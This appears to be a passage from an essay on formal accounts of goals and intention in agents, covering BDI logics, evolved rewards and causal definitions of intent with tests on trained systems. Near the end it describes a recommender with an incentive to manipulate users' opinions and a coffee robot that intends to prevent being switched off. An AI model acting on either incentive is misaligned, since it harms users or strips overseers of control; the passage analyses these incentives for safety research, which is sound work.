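where each *g* is the gain on one dimension and each *w* is its weight. Suppose that steadying a wobbling vase gains 4 on security of the surroundings and clearing up rubbish gains 5 on stewardship. With weights of 0.6 for security and 0.4 for stewardship, the vase comes first, by 2.4 to 2. If we swap the weights, the rubbish comes first, by 3 to 1.6.

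A language model proposes sub-goals based on the weights, a critic looks for better ones, and a conventional planning program turns the result into actions. An evaluator calculates the gains only after the actions are complete, so the sum is not a reward that trains the agent. But it has the same form as a reward with several components, and Zhang and colleagues describe the agent as generating its own objectives to maximize an internal sense of well-being.

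The agent chooses its own sub-goals, and nobody told it to steady the vase, so it depends less on instructions than an ordinary household robot does. But its designers selected the seven dimensions and set the weights. When they found that such agents can get stuck repeating themselves, for instance by cleaning a table that is already clean, they added a rule that similar actions bring diminishing gains. Editing two numbers gives the agent a different persona, and nothing in the formula makes this a loss for the agent. The objective is internal to the program and the agent makes its own daily choices, but that does not make the objective the agent's own in the sense that matters here.

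### Rewards that evolution selects

If the problem is that a person wrote the reward, we could try removing the person. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto observed that reinforcement learning does not specify the source of rewards. They proposed an evolutionary answer, which Singh and colleagues later developed.

Their method chooses an agent's reward function with a separate fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life. For each candidate reward function, an agent lives in an environment drawn from some range and learns from that reward. The fitness function then scores the resulting life, and the best reward function is the one with the highest average score.

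The winning reward need not match the fitness function. Imagine agents that live for 100 days, with fitness equal to the number of days on which they eat. Food is in a different place in each world but never moves. An agent rewarded only for eating wanders aimlessly and finds the food on day 60, so it eats on 40 days. An agent also rewarded for visiting new places finds it on day 20 and eats on 80 days. Selection would favour the second agent, although the fitness function doesn't reward curiosity. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the designer's goals and the agent's may need to differ when the agent has limited computing power.

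Animal experiments are consistent with this view. Singh and colleagues review evidence that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. An older theory held that animals value such things only because they have learned to associate them with food or relief from pain. But learned rewards fade unless the animal keeps experiencing the association, while exploring stays appealing without it. Children also begin to explore too soon after birth to have learned it in this way. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in these rewards just as it did the reward for food, and that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the behaviour contributes to reproductive success.

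This is a good account of how an animal could come to want something for its own sake. A rat doesn't explore in order to have descendants, even if it explores because exploring helped its ancestors reproduce. But the account leaves unclear what counts as failure by the rat's own standard. A rat with unlimited sugar water may do very well by its reward function but fail by the fitness function, because it ruins its health and leaves no offspring. The mathematics doesn't identify either function as the rat's own standard, and it would be the same if the fitness function were an engineer's sales target.

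### The regress

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that explanations of this kind move the problem without solving it. They hold that if an engineer supplies an agent's reward, "its normativity is borrowed, not generated", and that curiosity rewards only replace one human-designed objective with another. Deriving an animal's reward from bodily set points, such as a normal temperature, leaves the set points to be explained. Evolution is the usual explanation, but it has no purposes to pass on, and it requires living things that already maintain and reproduce themselves. They conclude that the explanation must end with the physical process by which a system keeps itself in existence.

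The argument establishes that a reward function doesn't fully explain an animal's goals. The claim that borrowed goals can't be one's own is more doubtful. A woman who got her love of the sea from her mother has borrowed it in the same sense, yet she is the one who is disappointed when a trip to the coast is cancelled. Hamidi and Deacon need to explain why the source of a goal matters more than what happens to the system when the goal isn't met, and they try to do so by appealing to self-maintenance.

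They also argue that a single reward can't represent the goals of living things. Suppose a day of foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and a 20 per cent risk of death, staying at home brings neither, and the animal's goal is to get as much food as it can with a risk of at most 10 per cent. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to forage, it gets 5 units of food on average with a 10 per cent risk of death, which is the best it can do. But the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the rewards for foraging and staying at home, so no choice of reward can make the coin toss better than both.

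The calculation is sound, but it doesn't settle whether animals have goals of this form. An animal that traded food against danger could be just as cautious, and a single number would describe its goals. Hamidi and Deacon also cite grass and grasshoppers as a case of incomplete preferences, since the two occupy different niches and neither is better than the other. This example is weaker because it compares two organisms, while the completeness condition concerns the preferences of one.

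### Goals that decide what counts as a state

In a Markov decision process, someone first describes the states and then assigns rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question this order in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. They start with a goal, which they define as a preference between probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Distributions that are equally good for the goal then belong to the same "telic state".

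In their example, a man chooses among six routes to a park. If he only wants to get there, all six belong to one telic state. If he also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass his favourite café form one state and the rest form another. This approach solves the cleaning robot's problem. The owner's goal already separates histories with two tools from histories with one, so no one has to notice afterwards that the robot needs a memory.

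Learning then means bringing one's behaviour closer to a desirable telic state. Amir and colleagues measure the distance by how unlikely the current policy is to produce the desired pattern. If the man now passes the café on a quarter of his walks and wants to pass it on all of them, the distance is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. It falls to 0.69 when he passes the café on half of his walks, and to zero when he passes it on every walk.

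They also try to explain how an agent could choose its goals. If goals determine what the agent values, choosing goals by those values would be circular, and a higher set of preferences would need a still higher set to justify it. They propose that an agent should favour goals whose telic states it can reach through small changes of policy. In a chess opening, for example, controlling the centre is a more useful goal than checkmate, because a player can usually plan only a few moves ahead. They argue that this stops the regress, because being able to reach the relevant states is desirable whatever the agent's goal.

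This is a plausible guide to choosing manageable goals, and it uses facts about the agent's own abilities that a reward function leaves out. But many goals are equally manageable. If a bakery is as easy to reach as the café, the criterion gives the man no reason to want coffee more than bread.

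## Intention as commitment to a plan

Intention here means commitment to a plan, not the reason for which someone acts. The philosopher Michael Bratman built his account of intention on the way a decision settles what to do. He develops it most fully in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). For example, a man who could stop for coffee as easily as for bread might decide on coffee. He may like coffee no better than before, but he stops comparing the two, takes the street to the café and checks that he has some change.

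### Neither a desire nor a belief

The woman who intends to fly to Rome on Friday may also want to stay at home. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) explains that, for Bratman, desires and intentions both move people to act, but a desire only potentially influences what someone does, while an intention controls it. She will therefore fly to Rome if nothing interferes before Friday.

Her intention is also more than a belief about the future. She may believe she will sleep badly on Thursday night without intending to. If she finds out she was wrong, she corrects the belief, but there is no plan for her to abandon.

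Between now and Friday, the intention also affects her thinking by giving her problems to solve, such as finding a ticket, and ruling out options that don't fit, such as the dinner at home. The plan can start out vague. Meyer and colleagues describe someone who intends to visit Paris in the spring and only later settles on a weekend, then on going by train, then on the seven o'clock train.

Bratman's explanation is that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so they can't work out the best course of action afresh every minute. But an intention that resists reconsideration will sometimes outlast its usefulness. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that people often fail to reconsider out of habit, without deciding not to, and that this can be rational if the habit serves them well. He limits the argument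 to these unreflective cases because of the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's objection to some moral theories, that someone who keeps a rule despite seeing that breaking it would be better is worshipping the rule.

### The two video games

It is natural to think that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. Bratman called this the Simple View, and attacked it in "Two Faces of Intention" (1984) with an example about an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he tries to hit a target with a missile, and there is a prize for hitting either. He knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. He tries for both anyway, to improve his chances, and hits the target on the left. The argument then runs as follows:

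1. He hit the left target intentionally, since he was trying to hit it and did so by skill.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit the left target.
3. He was trying for the right target in just the same way, so if he intended to hit the left one, he intended to hit the right one too.
4. He knew that he couldn't hit both, and it is irrational to intend things that one believes can't all be done.
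5. He was not irrational, because trying for both was a sensible way to win the prize.

He therefore did not intend both hits, and by the third premise he intended neither. He hit the left target intentionally without intending to hit it, so the Simple View is false.

Defenders of the Simple View, such as the philosopher Hugh McCann, reject the fourth premise. They hold that the player does intend each hit and that it can be reasonable to have intentions that can't all be carried out. This position is possible, but it gives up the consistency requirement that makes plans useful. If the woman could reasonably intend both to be in Rome on Friday and to be at home, her intention to fly would give her no reason to turn down the dinner.

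### Cohen and Levesque's definition

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque tried to define intention in terms of beliefs, goals and time. As Meyer and colleagues remark, this was a surprising way to formalise Bratman's theory, because Bratman had argued that intentions don't reduce to beliefs and desires.

In their logic, a world is a complete course of events on a single timeline. An agent *x* has two sets of worlds: those that *x* believes possible, and a smaller set, chosen from among them, that *x* is aiming for. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates the formulas, which need the following vocabulary:

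| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| BEL(*x*, *p*) | *p* is true in every world that *x* believes possible |
| GOAL(*x*, *p*) | *p* is true in every world that *x* has chosen |
| ¬*p* | *p* is false |
| *p* ∧ *q* | *p* and *q* are both true |
| *p* ∨ *q* | at least one of *p* and *q* is true |
| □*p* | *p* is true from now on |
| LATER(*p*) | *p* is false now but will be true at some time |
| BEFORE(*p*, *q*) | if *q* ever becomes true, *p* becomes true first or at the same time |
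| HAPPENS(*a*) | the act *a* happens next |
| DONE(*x*, *a*) | *x* has just done *a* |

GOAL alone is too weak to be intention. Every chosen world is one the agent believes possible, so whatever she believes inevitable is true in all of them. If the woman is certain the sun will rise tomorrow, the sunrise counts as one of her GOALs.

Cohen and Levesque therefore add conditions. An achievement goal is something that the agent believes is not yet the case:

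A-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER(*p*)) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*).

A persistent goal is an achievement goal that the agent will not drop until she believes either that she has achieved it or that it will never come about:

P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = A-GOAL(*x*, *p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER(*p*))).

Let *p* be "she is in Rome". She aims to be there later, she believes that she isn't there yet, and she will stop aiming for it only once she believes that she has arrived or that she never will.

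Intending an act *a* is then a special kind of persistent goal:

INTEND(*x*, *a*) = P-GOAL(*x*, DONE(*x*, BEL(*x*, HAPPENS(*a*))?; *a*)).

The question mark marks a condition that must be true at that moment, and the semicolon means "followed by". So she has a persistent goal of having boarded the plane immediately after believing that she was about to board it. The belief condition is there to exclude accidents. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Just before the collision, the man didn't believe he was about to kill his uncle, so he hasn't carried out his intention.

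The definition also partly fits the video-game player. No world he believes possible contains both hits, so he can't have both as goals. His goal can only be to hit one target or the other, which agrees with Bratman's verdict but leaves out that he is trying to hit each of them.

### The robot and the beer

Cohen and Levesque open their paper with a household robot called Willie, whose owner asks it for a beer. Willie agrees but never brings one, and explains that it intended to but decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed. The owner asks again, learns which brand is coming and says never mind, but Willie brings the beer anyway. After another repair, the owner asks for the last bottle in the house. Willie fetches it and smashes it on the way back. Its specifications required it to drop any commitment that was fulfilled or had become impossible, and smashing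 the last bottle made this one impossible.

Let *p* be "the owner has a beer". In the first episode, Willie gave up without believing *p* or □¬*p*, so by the definition it never had a persistent goal. In the second, the owner's "never mind" made a beer neither present nor impossible, so the definition would not let Willie drop the goal. Cohen and Levesque therefore add a further condition under which the agent can drop it, such as the owner no longer wanting a beer. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student without a key who plans to climb into his hall of residence, and drops the plan when someone else opens the door.

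The case of the smashed bottle is harder. Suppose Willie has the goal of delivering the beer but believes it is about to smash the last bottle, after which no beer will ever arrive. Then no beer arrives in any world Willie believes possible, and so none arrives in any world it has chosen, although its goal requires a beer to arrive in all of them. So Willie can't knowingly smash the bottle while it still has the goal. But it can drop the goal the moment it comes to believe it will smash the bottle, because it then also believes the beer will never arrive. The definition limits when a commitment can end, but it doesn't prevent an agent from creating the conditions that end it.

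The first episode also shows a problem with building persistence into the definition. The man who resolves to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette may have dropped his goal while he still believed he could reach it. If so, by this definition he never had a persistent goal of stopping, and therefore never intended to stop. But most people would say that he did intend to stop and failed to keep to it. The definition is therefore a poor way to represent failure by one's own standard, because it treats a broken commitment as one that never existed.

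### Intention as a primitive

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) followed Bratman more closely by making intention a basic attitude alongside belief and goal. ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention.) In its logic, a world is a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice. An agent who is unsure what the world is like considers several trees possible.

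An agent has one set of trees for her beliefs, another for her goals and a third for her intentions, and she intends *p* when *p* is true in every tree in the third set. Each belief tree must have a corresponding goal tree made by removing branches, and each goal tree must have an intention tree made in the same way. For example, she might believe that on Friday she can fly to Rome, take the train there or stay at home. A goal tree keeps the flight and the train, and an intention tree keeps only the flight.

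Rao and Georgeff describe commitment with separate rules about how intentions change. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success possible:

INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) U (BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇*p*))).

Here ◇ means "eventually", "inevitable" means on every branch, "optional" means on at least one branch, the arrow means "implies", and U means "until". An open-minded agent keeps an intention until it either believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal. A blindly committed Willie would keep trying to deliver the beer after smashing the last bottle, while a single-minded Willie would stop. An open-minded Willie would also stop when told "never mind", if that changed its goals.

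Since persistence is no longer part of what intention means, the smoker can have intended to stop and then given up too soon, though he isn't then a single-minded agent. The logic also distinguishes a thief who robs a bank from one who tries and fails, and both from one who never tries. This makes it better at describing how a system falls short of what it set out to do. But whoever builds the model still chooses which rule of commitment the agent ought to follow.

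### The visit to the dentist

A woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt, but she does not intend to be in pain. A logic of intention should allow this, which is difficult because the filling comes with pain in every world she believes possible.

For Cohen and Levesque, the pain does become a GOAL, but not necessarily a persistent one. Suppose the dentist phones on Tuesday to offer an anaesthetic. The patient keeps the goal of having the tooth filled but drops the goal of being in pain. She does so without believing that she has already suffered the pain or that she will never be in pain again, so she was never committed to it.

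Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if she stops expecting the pain. If the dentist doesn't call, and she expects pain right up to the moment she feels it, then the pain meets every condition for a persistent goal. So whether she is committed on Monday to the pain depends on whether the dentist calls on Tuesday. Creel notes that the definition handles many such cases but, as Cohen and Levesque admit, not all. He also points out that agents can be mistaken about their own commitments, since they may not know whether they meet the condition on dropping goals.

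In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the patient can have extra goal and intention trees that match none of her beliefs, including one in which the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. All her intention trees include the filling, but not all include the pain, so she intends only the filling, however firmly she expects the pain. She can still use that belief in planning, for example by bringing a painkiller.

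This gives the right answer, but it has three problems. One of the worlds she is committed to bringing about is one she believes impossible. She still intends every logical truth, for example that it will either rain or not rain. And the extra tree doesn't explain why she doesn't intend the pain. A masochist with the same beliefs might go to the dentist to be hurt, and to represent him we would just leave out the painless tree. The difference between them seems to be that the pain is his reason for going and not hers, which is why some later definitions of intention depend on what causes an act.

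### Goals that come true without effort

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist whose criticisms Creel tries to answer, found that Cohen and Levesque could prove that some goals will be achieved even if nobody acts on them. One of their theorems says that *p* will eventually come true if an agent has *p* as a persistent goal, is always right when he believes *p*, and won't come to believe that *p* is impossible before he drops the goal. In Singh's example, *p* is that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Singh could have this goal, never believe it was impossible, and never be mistaken when he believed Kohl was up there. By the theorem, Kohl would eventually reach the summit, even if neither man did anything to bring it about.

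The fault lies partly in assuming that nobody keeps an unachieved goal forever. If Singh must eventually drop the goal, and can't do so by despairing, the only remaining possibility is that Kohl achieves it. Rao and Georgeff prove similar theorems and acknowledge a similar weakness, because their results hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Neither logic connects intending something closely enough with bringing it about.

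Singh also showed that, on Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent who has just done something can't intend to do it again straight away, because an achievement goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true. Creel gives the example of a farmer who has just grown alfalfa and wants to grow it again next season, and proposes including the expected result in the intention, so that the farmer intends a new harvest and not just another planting.

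Rao and Georgeff (1995) report broader doubts about the approach. Decision theorists questioned whether agents need all three attitudes, while some social scientists questioned whether three were enough. Critics also complained that the logics lacked complete sets of axioms and were too slow to compute with. In their textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009), Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown treat formal definitions of intention with caution, as much less settled than the logic of knowledge and belief.

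### Intentions as a database

In "Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective" (2009), Shoham suggested describing how a hypothetical planning program keeps two databases consistent, a more modest aim than defining what an intention is. One database stores the program's beliefs, and the other stores its planned actions, each with a time. The program can't plan two incompatible actions for the same time or believe that the conditions for a planned action will be absent, and it assumes that the action will have its usual results.

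Suppose the database contains a flight to Rome on Friday morning and a dinner in Rome on Friday evening. The program believes it will be in Rome that evening only because of the planned flight. If it learns the airport will be closed, it has to delete the flight. Unless it can find another way to get there, it then has to delete the belief that it will be in Rome, and then the dinner.

This is close to what Bratman thought intentions were for, and it avoids the puzzles about persistence because the theory doesn't define commitment by what the agent will do in future. However, there can be more than one way to restore consistency. Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE*, adds preferences about how an agent's plans might play out, so the agent also considers which intentions are best when it revises them.

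### What a utility function leaves out

A utility function can rank the flight above the train, but it doesn't record that the woman has already decided to fly. If she were indifferent between them, her utilities could stay the same after she decided, even though she would now buy only the plane ticket. The logics of intention represent this change, how long the commitment lasts, and what would end it.

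Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, looked for such commitments in people's behaviour. In a simple computer game, participants steered towards either of two equally desirable destinations. When an unexpected drift left them closer to the other destination, they tended to keep going to the one they had first chosen, while a program that maximized expected utility switched. Participants also tended to avoid routes that would keep both destinations open.

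A decision theorist can reply that people dislike changing course, and add this dislike to the utilities. The revised utility function might then fit the player's choices, as one usually does once someone redescribes the outcomes. But it would have to depend on which destination the player had already settled on, which is the fact that the word "intention" was meant to describe.

None of these logics explains where an agent's goals come from. Willie's goal of fetching a beer comes from its owner, and the formulas would be the same if Willie had thought of it unprompted. Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, goes further than most by describing how desires change. He ranks possible states by how plausible and how desirable an agent finds them, without using numbers. In his example, two vehicles meet at a crossroads, and one learns that the other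 is an ambulance taking a patient to hospital. The first vehicle then ranks every state in which the ambulance loses no time above every state in which it loses time. The rule for revising the ranking is exact, but whoever applies it has to supply the new desire, and the rule would work equally well if that desire were to delay the ambulance.

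## Intention as the reason for an act

A woman and a masochist may have the same beliefs and keep the same dentist's appointment, but she goes for the filling and he goes for the pain. We can tell their intentions apart by asking what each would do if a mended tooth or the pain were coming anyway. She would stay at home if her tooth were about to heal by itself, but would still go if she were going to be in pain either way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this test to define the intention with which someone acts, as distinct from the commitment to a plan that Bratman studied.

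### A model of a decision

The definition uses structural causal influence models, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to study what a trained system has reason to influence. A decision variable lists the agent's options, chance variables describe the relevant parts of the world, and utility variables are numbers whose expected total the agent tries to maximize. Arrows run from each variable to those that directly depend on it, and never form a loop. If an arrow runs from a variable to the decision, the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

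Every variable except the decision has a function that calculates its value from the variables with arrows into it and from a background factor with a known probability. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy. After that, each setting, which is a choice of value for every background factor, determines everything that happens.

In Ward and colleagues' first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. His decision determines whether the garage burns, which in turn determines both the payout and whether the car is destroyed. Bob's utility depends on the payout and the loss of the garage, but not on the car, because he doesn't care about it.

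### Guaranteeing the outcome

In the simplest form of the definition, an agent intends an outcome of its act if guaranteeing that outcome under another act would make the other act just as good for the agent. To guarantee an outcome, we replace the function for the outcome's variable with a fixed value and leave the other functions unchanged.

The figures here are invented, because Ward and colleagues give none. The insurance pays 100 and losing the garage costs Bob 60, so burning it is worth 40 to him and leaving it alone is worth 0.

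| What happens whatever Bob does | Burning is worth | Not burning is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0 |
| The insurer pays 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Alice's car burns | 40 | 0 |
| The garage burns | 40 | 40 |

If the insurer is going to pay anyway, Bob does better by leaving the garage alone, so he intended the payout. If only the car is going to burn anyway, he still does better by starting the fire, so he didn't intend the car's destruction. In the last row, lightning is going to burn the garage anyway, and Bob gains nothing by starting the fire, so he intended the garage to burn, although he would rather have kept it.

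This version fails when someone acts for several reasons that are too weak on their own. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. Suppose these are worth 5, 4 and 3 to her and the donation costs 6, so that giving is worth 6 overall. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits without giving, keeping her money would be worth less than 6, but if she were guaranteed any two, it would be worth more. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that passes the test but would fail if any outcome were removed. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also starts to receive, doesn't, because any set that passes with the newsletter also passes without it.

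The last refinement deals with luck. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, but some signals get lost, and then a submarine chooses its direction at random. If it happens to choose the minefield, the spy wanted this but didn't intentionally cause it. So the definition guarantees outcomes only in particular settings, and again drops any setting that makes no difference. This excludes the settings where the signal got lost, because the submarine would have gone the same way whatever the spy did.

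Let *π* be the agent's policy, *π*′ an alternative, *Y* a set of variables and *W* the settings in which we fix them. The full condition is

expected utility of *π* ≤ expected utility of *π*′ when, in *W*, *Y* has the values that *π* would give it,

where no smaller choice of *Y* or *W* would do. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* in those settings.

### The earlier definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already used the idea of fixing outcomes in this way in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They first identified the variables that an agent intends to affect, using much the same test. They then held that the agent intends whichever possible values of those variables are best for it. They needed this second step for cases such as a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung, knowing that the operation may kill the patient.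 The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if it occurs.

Ward and colleagues found that the second step goes wrong when the best outcome depends on luck. Suppose a video app's recommendation program scores one point when a user watches what it recommends, and eight when he falls asleep with the app running, which no recommendation can cause. By the earlier definition, the program intends to get the eight points, which it can't influence, but doesn't intend the user to watch its recommendations, even though that outcome explains its choice of videos.

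The newer definition reverses both verdicts because it applies the test directly to outcomes in settings. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision actually causes that outcome. The definition still gives the right answer for the surgeon. Suppose surgery has a one in five chance of a cure worth 100, and operating reduces the total value by 1, so surgery is worth 19. If we guarantee survival in the settings where surgery would have worked, doing nothing is worth 20, so he intended the cure. If we instead guarantee death in the settings where surgery would have failed, doing nothing is still worth 0, so he did not intend death.

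Both definitions compare an act with a chosen set of alternatives, and the choice of alternatives can change which outcomes count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing her at 3, pleasing them at 2 and the effort at −1, so his job is worth 7. Compared with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, because not working would be worth at least 7 only if it also brought both. Compared with the other job, he intended only to impress her. This matches how people explain themselves, since a good answer to "Why did you do that?" depends on what the questioner thinks the person might have done instead. But it also means that the man's preferences and beliefs don't determine his intention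 unless someone also chooses the alternatives.

### The two bombers

Philosophers have long used an example of two wartime pilots to test accounts of means and side effects. According to Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, the example's present form comes from Bratman. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The strategic bomber attacks a military target, such as a munitions factory, and foresees that the raid will kill just as many civilians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, under the doctrine, causing a harm as a side effect of a good end can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

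To apply the definition, suppose that each pilot values victory at 100, the civilian deaths, which he regrets, at −30, and flying the mission at −10. Either raid is worth 60, and staying at base is worth 0. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would stay at base, because he would still get his victory and the total would be 70. He therefore intended the deaths, even though he regretted them. The strategic bomber would still fly, because the deaths gain him nothing if the factory is still standing and staying at base would be worth −30, so he didn't intend them.

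The terror bomber intends the civilians' deaths even if he claims that he only needed the enemy to believe they were dead. The deaths produce that belief, so guaranteeing the deaths would still win the war.

A harder case is a runaway trolley heading for five people, which someone can divert onto a loop where it will hit one man and stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether the person who diverts it intends the man's death depends on the model's variables. If the collision is a separate variable that causes both the death and the trolley's stopping, the person intends the collision but not the death. If the model has no separate variable for the collision, so that the death itself stops the trolley, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model fits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. That is a reasonable way to choose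 between models, but it requires us to know whether the person thinks of the collision and the death as separate events. Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has no clear solution.

Ordinary judgements of intention also depend on more than causal structure. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people more readily call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Someone might say that a man who diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower intended the death, but that a man who does so to save five people did not. By the causal definition, neither man intended it, because the workman's death is not what saves the flower or the five people. The definition departs from ordinary speech, but it suits the doctrine of double effect, which requires classifying harms as intended or unintended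 before judging them.

Lawyers have reason to want a broader definition. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance doesn't need the passengers to die, but it would be odd if this protected him from a murder charge. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) therefore includes oblique intent, which covers near-certain side effects. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave it out, so Bob doesn't intend the loss of Alice's car in their sense, though he might obliquely intend it.

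### Following the arrows

Part of the test requires only the diagram, not numbers. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through the outcome's variable to its utility. Ward and colleagues also prove that any diagram with such a path can be given functions and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome. The path therefore shows that the agent could intend the outcome, but not that it does.

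Everitt and colleagues had found the same condition for what they call an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has one if it could gain or lose utility by influencing a particular variable, apart from the agent's other effects. Their example is a program that recommends posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program has an incentive to change the opinions. It might stir up strong emotions to make the user's clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path from changed opinions to utility, but the program still has an incentive to show posts the user would like.

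An engineer can look for such incentives before training an agent, because they depend only on the decision problem, whereas an intention depends on the policy a particular agent has chosen. Both concern instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to find coffee beans, work an espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching the robot off before the coffee is ready. If any of these were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them. The robot's intention to stay on follows entirely from its designer's objective of getting coffee, even if the designer never thought about the off switch.

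### Intentions from behaviour

It is hard to find out what a trained network believes or what utilities it has, if any, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition that requires knowing neither. An observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and the observer has fixed nothing unnecessary, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome.

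They prove that this agrees with the original, subjective definition under two conditions. First, the agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it adopts a best policy after every possible intervention. Second, it must depart from the alternative policy only for a strict gain. If an optimal agent switches when an outcome is guaranteed, the new policy must be at least as good as the old one, which is the subjective test. In the other direction, if a guaranteed payout makes staying at home worth 100 and arson worth 40, an optimal Bob stays at home. The second condition handles ties, such as the one the lightning creates.

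Chisholm's example of a man who accidentally runs over the uncle he was on his way to kill shows why optimality matters. Ward and colleagues call the man Louis, and in their version he loses control of the car because he is so nervous. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian is a stranger whose death gains him nothing, so by the subjective definition he didn't intend to kill either the pedestrian or his uncle by running the pedestrian over. But if he had known that his uncle would die that day anyway, he wouldn't have been nervous about killing him and wouldn't have hit anyone. Fixing the uncle's death changes what Louis does, so a behavioural test would count the death as intended. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only optimal agents, but few real agents are optimal.

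A variant causes trouble for the subjective definition too. Suppose Louis recognises his uncle in the road, and the sight unnerves him so much that he loses control of the car. He now has the right belief, and his uncle dies as he wanted. If the model treats his swerve as a decision, then by this definition he intended the death, which seems wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber is so upset by the thought of dropping his companion that he lets go of the rope. They reply that the climber had no alternative at that moment, so he didn't let go intentionally. This gives the right answer, but only because someone has already decided which movements are choices.

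### Tests on trained systems

For reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues reinterpreted results from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they guaranteed that the agent would get the coin by putting it directly in front of the agent, the agent still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin, since guaranteeing the coin made no difference. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when a coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues didn't test every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which would be infeasible, so the first result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason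 on its own.

Another question is whether a change in actions is enough to show intention, or whether the policy must change too. Moving a coin can change a trained network's actions while its policy stays the same. If a change in actions is enough, a thermostat intends a warm room, because it leaves the heating off when someone lights a fire. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may cover a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

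They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, with single prompts, and counted a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to seek medical help.

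In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned bananas. If he had mentioned apples instead, it kept steering him towards bananas. The apple case is a control, showing that mentioning just any fruit wasn't enough to stop the hints. The aspirin test had no such control, so a different added sentence might also have changed the advice. When the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get him to say "monkey" and then moved on, as it should if it intended the means as well as the end.

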